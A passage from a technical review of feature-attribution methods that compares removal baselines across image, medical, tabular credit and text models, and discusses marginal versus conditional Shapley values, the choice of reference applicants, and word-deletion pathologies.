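*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces "layer masking", which hides parts of an image without retraining the network. The method tracks the hidden area through the network's layers. Before each convolution, it extends the visible values slightly into the hidden area, using averages of neighbouring cells, so that the filters don't detect an artificial edge. It then discards every result that depends only on hidden cells. With up to half of the patches removed at random, ResNet-50 classified more than 70% of ImageNet images correctly.

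They also showed that the shape of a hidden area matters. Removing random patches harmed ResNet-50 more than removing the most important ones first, because scattered squares resemble a crossword, while important patches tend to form one connected area. A hole with the outline of an object can also reveal the object's class. Segments that follow object boundaries make explanations easier to read, but they are especially likely to leak information when hidden.

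Transformers are not immune if patches are blacked out instead of deleted. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, it switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on altered images (q_k) and on complete ones (p_k):

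bias = Σ_k q_k · log( q_k / p_k )

If a classifier predicts "tumour" for 50% of complete scans but only 10% of altered ones, the bias is 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. This shift is not an error if the black patches cover the tumours, because "healthy" is then a reasonable answer. But Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift persisted when they avoided blacking out the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

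Their remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its logits z with a linear formula, Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for an altered image matches the original prediction for the complete one. For a two-class model, W and b contain six numbers in total. On the brain scans, the correction improved both LIME and SHAP explanations, judged by whether the highest-ranked patches were enough to preserve the prediction. But the target remains "tumour" even when the hidden patches contain the tumour, so the correction may also undo changes in the prediction that reflect a real loss of evidence.

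### A healthy version of the patient as the baseline

Black is an especially poor baseline when low values are a sign of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives two medical examples. Manometry records the pressure along the oesophagus during a swallow, and some disorders appear as an absence of the normal pressure. In a chest X-ray, a collapsed lung can leave a dark area filled with air. In both cases a baseline of zeros matches the diseased values, so the difference between input and baseline, which Integrated Gradients multiplies by the averaged gradient, is close to zero where it should be largest.

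One proposal is that a medical baseline should give little evidence for the disease, be a plausible image, and stay close to the patient's own image. A generated healthy version of the same scan, called a counterfactual, is meant to meet all three conditions. Integrated Gradients then explains the change in output between the healthy version and the actual scan.

Geiger and colleagues generated these images in two ways. The first used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a scan into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the scan from them. The researchers adjusted these numbers until the classifier labelled the reconstruction healthy with 99% confidence. The second used a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it step by step while steering towards the class "healthy". This method does not use the classifier.

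They tested the baselines on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans in which the diseased area had been marked. The table gives the share of the total attribution that fell outside the marked area, so lower is better:

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (black) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones (white) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
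| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy training images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Healthy version, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The brain scans support the explanation in terms of colour, since tumours mostly appear bright in them and black is by far the best of the simple baselines. The manometry results fit it less well, because white does slightly worse than black even though low pressure indicates disease. This is probably because white differs from all low-pressure areas, so the healthy ones receive credit too.

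Healthy training images do little better than randomly selected ones. They come from other patients, so they differ from the input in anatomy as well as disease. Most of the advantage seems to come from matching the individual patient.

On chest X-rays, the generated healthy versions barely improve on a blurred input. The generators were also least successful on these images. Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal features to measure how far the generated images were from real healthy ones. For chest X-rays, the distance was 348 for the diffusion model and 388 for the VAE, not much below the 414 for diseased images. For brain scans, the VAE reduced the distance from 1,240 to 291.

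Even in the best manometry result, 72% of the attribution falls outside the marked area. This may not be an error, because the marks show where specialists see the disease and the classifier may use other parts of the image. A synthetic experiment avoids some of this uncertainty. The researchers inserted tumour-shaped objects into healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them, so each original scan was an exact healthy version of the altered one. The attributions became gradually less accurate as the baseline moved from the original scan towards the generated versions and then towards black.

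### What the filling model adds to the explanation

A generated fill depends on what the inpainting model has learned, and this can distort the explanation of the classifier. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog whose snout is hidden. An inpainter may draw another snout, because that is the most likely completion. Suppose the classifier's probability for "dog" is 0.90 with the original snout, 0.88 with the generated one and 0.30 with no snout. The snout's score, measured as the drop in probability, is then 0.02 instead of 0.60, although the classifier relies on it heavily.

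The value 0.02 correctly reflects how little the snout adds to what the rest of the dog already reveals, which is what conditional removal measures and what Zintgraf and colleagues wanted. But it is misleading for someone who wants to know which pixels the classifier uses, as people debugging a classifier usually do. Deleting a transformer's tokens or masking a convolutional network's layers comes closer to answering that question, because neither method generates a replacement snout.

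The fill can also be wrong by the standards of the first question. When Agarwal and Nguyen used their inpainter to replace everything in an image except a bird, it put feathers and beaks into the background, because it had learned to complete scenes rather than invent one around an isolated object. They therefore recommend it for removing objects but not backgrounds, though LIME's random selections can require removing both.

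One concern about the medical baselines is circular reasoning. The VAE changes a scan until the classifier labels it healthy, so it may alter whatever affects the classifier's output, whether or not this is related to the disease. The diffusion model cannot do this because it never uses the classifier, and it still did better than every simple baseline on all three datasets. The explanations also do more than show where the generator changed the image. When Geiger and colleagues used the difference between the scan and its healthy version as the heatmap, 87% to 97% of it lay outside the marked areas. Combining that difference with the classifier's gradients lowered the share outside those areas in every case.

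But the generator still determines which parts of the image can receive credit. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise diseased X-rays by a white marker that one hospital prints in the corner. If the generator repairs the lung and leaves the marker alone, the marker has the same value in the original and generated images, so it scores exactly zero. The heatmap would concentrate on the lung and look better by the measure in the table, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on the marker. A second explanation with a black baseline could reveal that reliance, because the white marker differs from black.

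## A table of applicants whose columns are correlated

A table of loan applicants is already divided into named columns, so it doesn't need to be segmented like a photograph, and other applicants' records can supply values for absent columns. But the columns are usually correlated. People who use most of their available credit are also more likely to have missed payments, and several columns may record the same missed payment. Replacing one column while keeping the rest can therefore create an applicant who could not exist. It is also unclear whether to attribute a prediction to one column or divide the attribution among similar columns.

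### Columns, blocks and indicators

The simplest input part is a column with its raw value, such as an income of $40,000. Categories need more care. Most models accept only numbers, so developers often give each category its own indicator column, which is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Housing might become three columns, "rents", "owns" and "has a mortgage". If a method removes these columns one at a time, it can create an applicant who both rents and owns, or who fits none of the three categories.

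Suppose renting adds 0.6 to the log-odds of default, owning subtracts 0.4, and a mortgage has no effect. Compared with an owner, a renter gets a score of 0.6 for "rents" and 0.4 for "owns", although both scores come from the same fact. Housing scored as a single part gets 1.0. In this linear model the indicator scores add up to the housing score, but in a model with interactions they generally do not.

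Numerical columns can depend on one another in the same way. Utilisation is the balance on a credit line divided by its limit, so Sudjianto and Burakov treat limit, balance and utilisation as one block and always replace all three together. This makes the explanation less specific, because the applicant cannot tell from a high score for the block whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

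### Ranges in tabular LIME

By default, LIME's version for tables scores ranges of values. It divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. An input part is then a statement such as "income is between $30,000 and $45,000". A row's entry in the on/off vector is one if the row falls into the same bin as the explained row, and zero otherwise.

To create an altered row, LIME picks a bin at random for each column. It then draws a value from a normal distribution that has the mean and spread of the training data in that bin and is cut off at the bin's edges. It treats every column separately, so the altered rows contain no trace of the correlations in the table. If k of the d columns land in a different bin, the row gets this weight in the linear fit:

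π = exp( −k / (1.5 · d) )

A row that differs in every column still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, compared with 1 for one that matches in every column. The default explanation is therefore much less local than LIME's name implies.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the coefficients become when the number of altered rows is large. Columns that the model ignores get a score of zero. If the model is linear with coefficient λ_j for column j, the score is:

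b_j = λ_j · (mean of the row's own bin − average of the other bins' means)

The exact value in the row does not appear in the formula. For a column spread evenly between −10 and 10 and a coefficient of 2, the scores are:

| Value in the row | Tabular LIME, 4 bins | Tabular LIME, 5 bins | Shapley value, marginal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6.7 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0 | 2 |
| 4.9 | 6.7 | 10 | 9.8 |
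| 9 | 20 | 20 | 18 |

With four bins, the values 1 and 4.9 fall in the same bin and get the same score, while −1 and 1 fall on opposite sides of a boundary and get opposite scores. With five bins, −1 and 1 both fall in the middle bin. That bin's mean equals the average of the other four bins' means, so the score is zero however large the coefficient is. When Garreau and von Luxburg switched from four bins to five in an experiment with ten such columns, all ten scores dropped to nearly zero.

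They also proved that any two rows with the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. This makes explanations stable within a bin, but the scores cannot add up to each row's own prediction. For nonlinear models, changing how quickly the weights fall with k can reverse the sign of a score.

Sokol and Flach trace part of the problem to the on/off vector. If a food contains 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams, versions with no sugar and with pure sugar can both count as "sugar absent", although the model may respond to them in opposite ways. Dividing the column into more bins does not help, because the vector merges all bins except the one containing the row's value. They conclude that more than three ranges per column bring no benefit, and that the boundaries on either side of the explained value matter most.

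The linear fit also depends on how many altered rows fall into each bin. Suppose a model outputs 1 for rows that share both of an applicant's bins and 0 for all others. If a quarter of the sampled values in each column fall into the applicant's bin, an unweighted fit gives each column a coefficient of 0.25. If half of them do, each coefficient is 0.5, even though the model, the applicant and the bins are the same.

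Sokol and Flach propose choosing the boundaries with a decision tree, which splits columns where the outcome changes. On a dataset of Boston house prices, a tree with 80 regions separated high from low values better than the 441 regions that quartile bins produced. On a diabetes dataset, the tree had 224 regions and the quartile bins produced 428. These tests used the recorded outcomes in place of a model's predictions, so they show that trees can find good boundaries but not how much the final explanations improve.

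### When zero is the code for a group

A table may use 0 for an amount of money, a missing entry or a category, so a baseline of zeros has no consistent meaning across columns. In Chen and colleagues' example from the start of this report, a man's gender scored 0 when men were coded 0, because the baseline was also a man, and −10 when men were coded 1, because the baseline was then a woman.

Using the average as the baseline removes this dependence in a linear model. If half the people in the data are men, the man's gender scores −5 under either coding. But nobody in the table has a gender value of 0.5, and other models may handle such a value differently. If the average were 0.6, a decision tree that splits at 0.5 would treat the average applicant as a member of the majority group, coded 1.

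Averages make even less sense when three or more categories are numbered arbitrarily. If renting is 0, owning is 1 and a mortgage is 2, the average of a renter and a mortgage holder is an owner. A background distribution avoids this because every value in it comes from a real row. We still have to decide whether the values still present should influence which rows are used.

### Credit for a column that the model never reads

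The model in this example outputs the table's first column, f = x₁, and does not use the second column, x₂. Both columns have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. The row to explain is (1, 1).

With both columns absent, the average output is 0. With x₁ present, it is 1 under either removal rule. The rules differ only when x₂ is present and x₁ is absent. Marginal removal ignores x₂ and averages x₁ over the whole table, which gives 0. Conditional removal averages x₁ over rows in which x₂ is 1, which gives 0.9. The Shapley values follow from these numbers:

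| Removal rule | v, only x₁ present | v, only x₂ present | v, both present | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Under conditional removal, x₂ gets almost half of the credit. When it enters first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, because it is informative about x₁. When it enters second, it adds nothing, so its average contribution is 0.45.

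The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values can't be used to choose between the two results, because x₂ does change the conditional value function. Only marginal removal guarantees that a column scores zero if the model doesn't use it. Many people expect this guarantee, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Two other models make the contrast clearer. On most rows of this table, x₁, x₂ and their average are close to each other, so the three models below make similar predictions. Their scores for the row (1, 1) are:

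| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 and 1 | 0.45 and 0.55 |

Marginal scores show which column each model uses. Conditional scores differ little between the models, because they mostly measure the information the columns carry about the prediction.

### The case for each removal rule

In *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (2020), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defended marginal removal as an intervention on the model's inputs. As Chen and colleagues explain, changing a number on its way into the program does not change the applicant, so nothing makes the other columns change with it. x₁ and x₂ may have a common cause in the world, but x₂ has no effect on the program's output, so an explanation of the program should give it zero.

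Two other groups object that marginal removal runs the model on rows that cannot occur. They argue that the model's output on such rows is an accident of training and should not affect the explanation of a real prediction. Aas, Jullum and Løland extended KernelSHAP to dependent columns in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, and Frye and colleagues proposed neural networks for the same purpose in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*.

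A small table illustrates the objection. One column records whether an applicant has a credit card, and the other records whether the card's limit is above zero. Half the rows are (0, 0), half are (1, 1), and no others are possible. The model outputs the value in the first column, except on the impossible row (1, 0), where it outputs 11. For the row (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5. The marginal scores for this row are 3 and −2.5, but they would be 0.5 and 0 if the model output 1 on the impossible row. Both conditional scores are 0.25 in either case.

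One argument for marginal removal is that the scores of 3 and −2.5 reveal a real defect, which will matter as soon as somebody enters a limit incorrectly. Knowing this helps a developer, but it doesn't help a customer with a valid record understand the decision. Querying a model on off-distribution inputs also makes its explanations easier to manipulate, since someone can change the model's behaviour on impossible rows without affecting any real prediction.

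The disagreement matters most for protected characteristics. Suppose x₂ is an applicant's ethnicity, suitably coded, and x₁ is a strongly correlated column such as neighbourhood income. The conditional score for ethnicity is 0.45 because the model's output is correlated with ethnicity through a proxy, while the marginal score is 0 because the model doesn't use ethnicity as an input. An auditor might miss the proxy if shown only the marginal score, or wrongly accuse the lender of including ethnicity in the model if shown only the conditional score.

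In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on the application. In their loan experiment, applicants could try to lower their predicted risk by changing the columns that contributed most to it to average values. The risk fell further when they chose columns using marginal scores, because conditional scores led some applicants to columns with little or no effect on the model. In a second experiment, conditional scores were better for discovering relationships in biological data.

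The loan experiment favours marginal removal almost by design, since changing one column and leaving the rest alone is an intervention on the model's inputs. The experiment shows how to lower a model's score, but a real applicant who pays off a debt would change the balance, the utilisation and perhaps later the number of missed payments, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller.

The same paper describes a mortality model that does not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index a high importance, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model uses. A medical researcher may welcome this result as a clue about health, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what to measure before running the model.

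How a model is trained can narrow the gap between the two rules' scores. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, so it tends to spread weight over correlated columns. This moves a model from x₁ towards (x₁ + x₂)/2, for which both rules give the same scores.

### Defects of both rules, and causal alternatives

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues criticised both rules in *Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures*, also from 2020. Marginal removal depends on the model's behaviour on unrealistic rows, while conditional removal makes the scores depend on which redundant columns are in the table. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, each scores 0.5 at (1, 1). With a second copy, each of the three scores 0.33. A bank that stores the same missed payment in more columns would make each column look less important, even if its model reads only one. The user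 would first have to decide which columns belong in the explanation.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that repairing these defects requires causal reasoning. Several methods therefore use a graph of which columns cause which. If income affects credit use but not the reverse, for example, such a method can attribute to income its indirect effect through credit use. Chen and colleagues consider these methods less practical because the causal graph is rarely known in practice. They also point out that correlated columns cause difficulty beyond Shapley values. In linear regression, two equally accurate models can give such columns quite different coefficients.

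Sometimes the dependence between columns is known exactly. *RelShap* (2026) considers a table in which the first column determines the second, as a postcode might determine a region. When the first is present, the method uses this rule to fill in the second. When only the second is present, it averages over all values of the first, because many postcodes share a region.

In a linear model, this moves half of the second column's marginal score to the first. Suppose the model uses only the second column, with a coefficient of 2, and that column's value is 4 while its average is 2.5. The marginal scores for the first and second columns are 0 and 3, and the new scores are 1.5 and 1.5. Computing the new scores doesn't require estimating a conditional distribution, but they again give credit to a column the model doesn't use.

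### Estimating the conditional scores

Marginal removal is easy to compute, because any set of rows can supply the absent values. Recent releases of SHAP's tree explainer use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The explainer's older "path-dependent" setting approximates conditional removal from the number of training rows that went down each branch. The approximation can be poor. For a tree that splits only on x₁, it would give x₂ a score of zero, because no branch depends on x₂. The true conditional score is 0.45.

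The direct way to estimate a conditional average is to average over the rows that match the present values. Chen and colleagues use the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall to show why this fails. Perhaps nobody else in the table has exactly this height, so the average would include only one row. Accepting heights within 0.025 feet helps, but matches become scarce again when several columns are present.

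Other methods fit a model to estimate the conditional averages. If the columns are assumed to be jointly normal, a formula gives the conditional distributions, but the scores may be wrong if the columns are not jointly normal. A generative model can draw absent values for any set of present ones. A surrogate model predicts the original model's average output directly from the present values, which takes only one run for each set. Frye and colleagues found surrogates more accurate than generative models. All of these methods are hard to check on real data because the true conditional averages are unknown.

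Sudjianto and Burakov simulated the credit records, so they could check their estimates of default risk given only some of the columns. Training a separate model to reproduce the full model's probabilities gave more accurate estimates than training one on the recorded defaults. Each recorded outcome is a yes or no that depends a lot on chance, and a good model's probabilities have already averaged out much of that chance.

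Computation is another obstacle, since Sudjianto and Burakov needed 62 regressions for six blocks of columns and each additional block roughly doubles the number. Tabular foundation models avoid this retraining. TabPFN, for example, is a neural network trained in advance to make predictions for new tables, using example rows that the user supplies with each query. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* reports experiments on simulated and real data in which TabPFN gave the best results in most cases. In the others, it was only slightly worse than the best method and took a fraction of the time.

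These advances reduce the error in conditional scores but do not usually measure it for a given prediction. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* derives confidence intervals for a column's conditional importance, but only over a whole dataset.

### Scoring correlated columns as a group

A user can group two columns that carry nearly the same information into one input part to avoid dividing the attribution between them. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, tried this on simulated credit card applications with ten columns. They trained a neural network to predict default and declined applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 0.25. They explained the log-odds with Shapley values, using a fixed, low-risk record as the baseline.

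One declined applicant had a default probability of 0.858, against 0.016 for the baseline. The difference in log-odds was 5.91. Nair and colleagues divided it first among the ten columns and then among five groups:

| Group | Columns scored separately | Group scored as one part |
|---|---|---|
| Past-due accounts and amount | 1.850, 0.984 and 1.712 | 4.476 |
| Credit age | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Balances | 0.028 and −0.201 | −0.328 |
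| Utilisation | −0.001 and −0.024 | −0.018 |
| Credit inquiries | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Credit age looks about as important as any one of the past-due columns when the columns are scored separately, but past-due debt counts two and a half times as much as credit age when the columns are grouped. The grouped scores also differ slightly from the sums of the separate ones. Scoring the columns separately includes contradictory records, with four past-due accounts but no amount past due. Grouping removes these records, but the values of different groups may still conflict.

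Grouping makes the choice between marginal and conditional removal less important, but only if the groups are nearly independent of each other. Grouping also hides differences between columns that may matter. For example, if a model uses one of the past-due columns incorrectly, we can't tell which one from the group's score.

### Choosing the applicants for comparison

A removal rule needs reference records, and the choice of records determines what the scores explain. Consider a linear model in which the log-odds of default are 4 times utilisation, plus the number of missed payments, minus 0.1 times the years of credit history, plus a constant. A declined applicant has a utilisation of 0.8, two missed payments and two years of history. The scores depend on who the applicant is compared with:

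| Reference | Reference values (utilisation, missed payments, years) | Score of utilisation | Score of missed payments | Score of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, on average | 0.5, 0.5, 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Approved applicants, on average | 0.3, 0.1, 12 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Most similar approved applicant | 0.4, 2, 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with everyone who applied, this person stands out most for missed payments. When the comparison is with those who got a loan, utilisation matters slightly more than missed payments. The most similar approved applicant had missed just as many payments and had an equally short history, so utilisation explains the whole difference between the two. All three explanations are correct, but a risk manager would probably want the first and the applicant would probably want the third.

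Merrick and Taly developed this view of references in *The Explanation Game*. They start from the fact that Shapley values under marginal removal are averages of single-baseline Shapley values, one for each reference record. An explanation is therefore a collection of comparisons, and the user should choose references that suit the question. An average can hide the individual comparisons. If an applicant's utilisation is 0.5, and half the references have 0.2 and half have 0.8, the scores in the example are 1.2 and −1.2, which average to zero, as if utilisation had no effect. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend looking at how the scores vary across references.

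In the United States, lenders that decline an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Sudjianto and Burakov report that Regulation B, which implements this rule, and its official interpretations allow several ways of selecting the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. The reasons must relate to factors that the lender considered or scored. This is a strong argument against using conditional removal to select these reasons, because that method could select a column that the model doesn't use.

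The main reason given for declining an applicant can depend on which narrowly approved applicants are used for comparison. In their simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov explained the score of a declined applicant with a recent serious delinquency and a utilisation of 53%. When they compared this applicant with a random sample of narrowly approved applicants, delinquency contributed most. They then used only the narrowly approved applicants whom the model's decision trees had sorted most similarly to the declined one. These had similar delinquency histories but an average utilisation of only 27%, and revolving credit became the main reason.

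Choosing similar references removes from the explanation whatever the applicant shares with them. This helps an applicant who wants to know what separates them from people in a comparable position, but it can hide a serious problem. The shared delinquency still raises the applicant's predicted risk, and clearing it up might do more for a future application than reducing utilisation.

Nair and colleagues discuss three kinds of single reference. Common practice is to use a very good record, with values near the best in each column, though they consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. A lender can also use the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan, which shows the smallest sufficient change, or the nearest such point reachable by changing only columns the applicant can influence. References that differ between applicants are harder to explain to customers,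 and the approval boundary is an estimate.

The baseline's distance from the decision boundary also matters. Another applicant in the same study had a default probability of 0.294, just above the limit of 0.25, and missed approval by 0.22 in log-odds. But the baseline had a probability of 0.016, so the explanation divided up a log-odds difference of 3.24 between the applicant and the baseline. Credit age received 59% of it and recent credit inquiries 31%. These shares explain why the applicant was riskier than a very safe customer, and about 93% of that difference lay on the approved side of the limit.

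### Experiments with baselines for tables

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, 2021) compared baselines on five tables covering physical activity, card fraud, crime in communities, spam and criminal reoffending. They used KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP (a faster version for neural networks), DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. To test a baseline, they replaced the highest-scoring columns with random noise and measured how much the classifier's F1 score fell. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. A steep fall suggests that the highest-scoring columns were important to the classifier.

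No baseline was consistently best. A constant, a blurred row, the row with normally distributed noise added, and a sample of training rows all did well on average. Uniform noise and the maximum distance baseline often did no better than a random baseline.

Uniform noise was among the better baselines for photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that it does worse here because values in a table are distributed less evenly, so uniform draws often produce unrealistic rows. They hypothesize more broadly that a baseline works better the more closely it follows the data. The good result for added noise fits this hypothesis less well than they suggest, because that baseline is centred on the row being explained and not on the data as a whole.

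Haug and colleagues standardised the numerical columns to have an average of zero, so a constant of zero represents an average applicant rather than one with no income and no debts. Its success therefore does not carry over to a table of raw values. Blurring is odd for tables because neighbouring columns have no special relationship, so they averaged it over 1,000 random column orders, which made it behave almost like a constant.

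On the fraud data, however, all the baselines did equally well. KernelSHAP did poorly on the table with 561 columns whatever the baseline, probably because it could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of columns. In a table that wide, estimation error can matter more than the choice of baseline.

### A baseline on the decision threshold

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, choose a baseline according to the decision that the model supports. If a bank declines everyone with a default probability above 0.5, a probability of exactly 0.5 favours neither decision. They therefore look for a "neutral" baseline, an input for which the model's output equals the threshold. The scores then add up to the applicant's distance from the threshold, which removes the problem of the applicant who was just above the limit.

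Many inputs give an output at the threshold, so a further rule must select one. For a single-layer model, Izzo and colleagues set each column that raises the output to its p-th percentile and each column that lowers it to its (100 − p)-th percentile. They increase p until the output reaches the threshold. This treats the columns equally even when their distributions differ greatly.

For example, let the log-odds of default be −1 + debt − income, where both columns have a standard normal distribution. A probability of 0.5 means log-odds of 0, so debt minus income must be 1. The rule gives a debt of 0.5 and an income of −0.5, which are the 69th and 31st percentiles. An applicant with a debt of 2 and an income of 0 has log-odds of 1:

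| Baseline | Log-odds at the baseline | Score of debt | Score of income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (0, 0) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral applicant (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

An average income looks irrelevant in the first row but counts in the applicant's favour in the second, because someone at the threshold has a lower income.

Izzo and colleagues tested the neutral baseline on 100 synthetic datasets with five independent columns and on records of credit card clients. As they removed columns, only the neutral baseline moved the model's log-odds steadily towards zero in both tests. Its definition almost guarantees this, since removing every column leaves an input at the threshold. They then replaced the highest-scoring columns with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much performance dropped. A background distribution of data rows did best on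 the synthetic data, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data. Izzo and colleagues consider the two about equally good at ranking columns.

For a network with several layers, the method finds a separate baseline for each neuron in the first hidden layer, and the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The method also ignores correlations between columns when it chooses each column's percentile. If most of the people with the highest debts in a table also have high incomes, an applicant with fairly high debt and fairly low income may be neutral for the model but rare among the bank's customers.

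## Words deleted, masked or replaced in a sentence

The words of a sentence depend on one another even more than the columns of a loan table do. Their order carries meaning, and removing one short word can turn praise into criticism. Suppose a classifier reads the review "The acting is not bad" and gives it a probability of 0.70 of being positive. Deleting "not", "bad" or both changes the probability as follows:

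| Text | Probability of a positive review |
|---|---|
| The acting is not bad | 0.70 |
| The acting is bad | 0.05 |
| The acting is not | 0.35 |
| The acting is | 0.50 |

### Tokens, words and phrases

If "not" and "bad" are the input parts and the other three words stay fixed, deleting one word at a time gives "not" a score of 0.65 and "bad" a score of 0.35. "Bad" seems to support a positive review only because the text without it ends in a bare negation. The Shapley values are 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", because they also count the effect of each word when the other is absent, and "bad" without "not" lowers the probability by 0.45. If "not bad" is a single part, it scores 0.20.

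The phrase score matches how people read the sentence, but it doesn't show how the classifier handles the two words. It would also be 0.20 if the classifier ignored "bad" and treated "not" as a sign of a good review.

Language models divide text into tokens, which can be fragments of words and hard to interpret. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) scored each token of a prompt by how much it raised the probability of the model's reply. One prompt began with the label "Passage", which the models read as two tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, the fragment "age" had a negative score because the model's probabilities favoured "entence" in that position, as in "Sentence". Changing the label to "Sentence" or to the nonsense word "Passentence" produced a more coherent reply. A user who saw only "age" highlighted could easily think that the reply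 concerned age.

Deleting tokens can break up numbers in the same way. *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) explains a language model that predicts income or heart disease from a table row written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". If a method deletes the token "5" from "Age: 50", the model receives "Age: 0", and its prediction may change because of the absurd value. *TABSHAP* therefore deletes the whole field, name and value together, and leaves the surrounding instructions alone. The shortened row is still well formed, but Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the model on complete rows, so a row with only three fields is still off-distribution.

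Their method scores a field by how much it helps keep the class probabilities close to those for the complete row. It then subtracts the lowest score from every score and rescales the results to add up to one. Scores of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 become 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so a field that pulled the model away from its final prediction looks merely irrelevant.

### What the model receives in place of a word

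Five removal rules are common for text. Applied to "not" in the example, they have these effects:

| Removal rule | What the model receives | Grammatical? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The acting is bad" | Yes | Reversed |
| Padding or mask token | A special token between "is" and "bad" | No | Depends on the model's training |
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros between "is" and "bad" | No | Depends on how the model reacts to zeros |
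| Blocked attention | All five positions, with "not" cut off from the rest | Much as with deletion | Probably reversed |
| Sampled word | "The acting is really bad", or the original sentence again | Usually | Often reversed |

A padding token is filler that brings short texts up to a common length. A mask token marks a hidden word for the model to predict, as in the training of BERT, a language model that uses the words on both sides of a gap. Transformers pass information between positions through attention, so blocking attention to a word keeps its information from reaching the other words.

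Deleting "not" leaves an ordinary sentence, so the classifier's low probability for it is not a result of malformed input. But the shortened review expresses an opinion at least as definite as the original's, so the deletion has not produced an absence of information. Deleting "bad" leaves an unfinished sentence that expresses hardly any opinion. The same rule therefore compares the review with its opposite when the deleted word is "not", and with a fragment when it is "bad".

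### Confident answers to shortened questions

Fragments can do harm because models often do not become less confident when the words that justify their answers are missing. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed this by repeatedly removing the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. A word's importance was the drop in the answer's probability after deleting it, approximated from the gradient.

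One question about a paragraph on Nikola Tesla was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model still gave the right answer when only the word "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues ran this test on three datasets: SQuAD (questions about a paragraph), SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and VQA (questions about an image). They shortened only the question or the second sentence and kept the paragraph, first sentence or image complete. They also asked people to answer the original and the shortened versions:

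| Dataset | People's score, original (%) | People's score, shortened (%) | Average words left | Average words left after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| SNLI | 76.4 | 27.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The SNLI scores are for sentences that follow from the first one. For contradictions, people's accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 60.6%. Some fragments also keep more meaning than their length suggests. For example, the model answered "yellow" to "Flower?" next to a photograph of a yellow flower, which is a reasonable answer.

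Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for confident answers to complete questions, but never for doubt about fragments. Some surprising scores still describe the model correctly. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" was the least important word, although the paragraph described where two different teams practised. The low score was correct, because the model was not relying on the team's name. But scores could also change abruptly. In another question, removing one other word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

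To reduce the problem, they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about shortened inputs:

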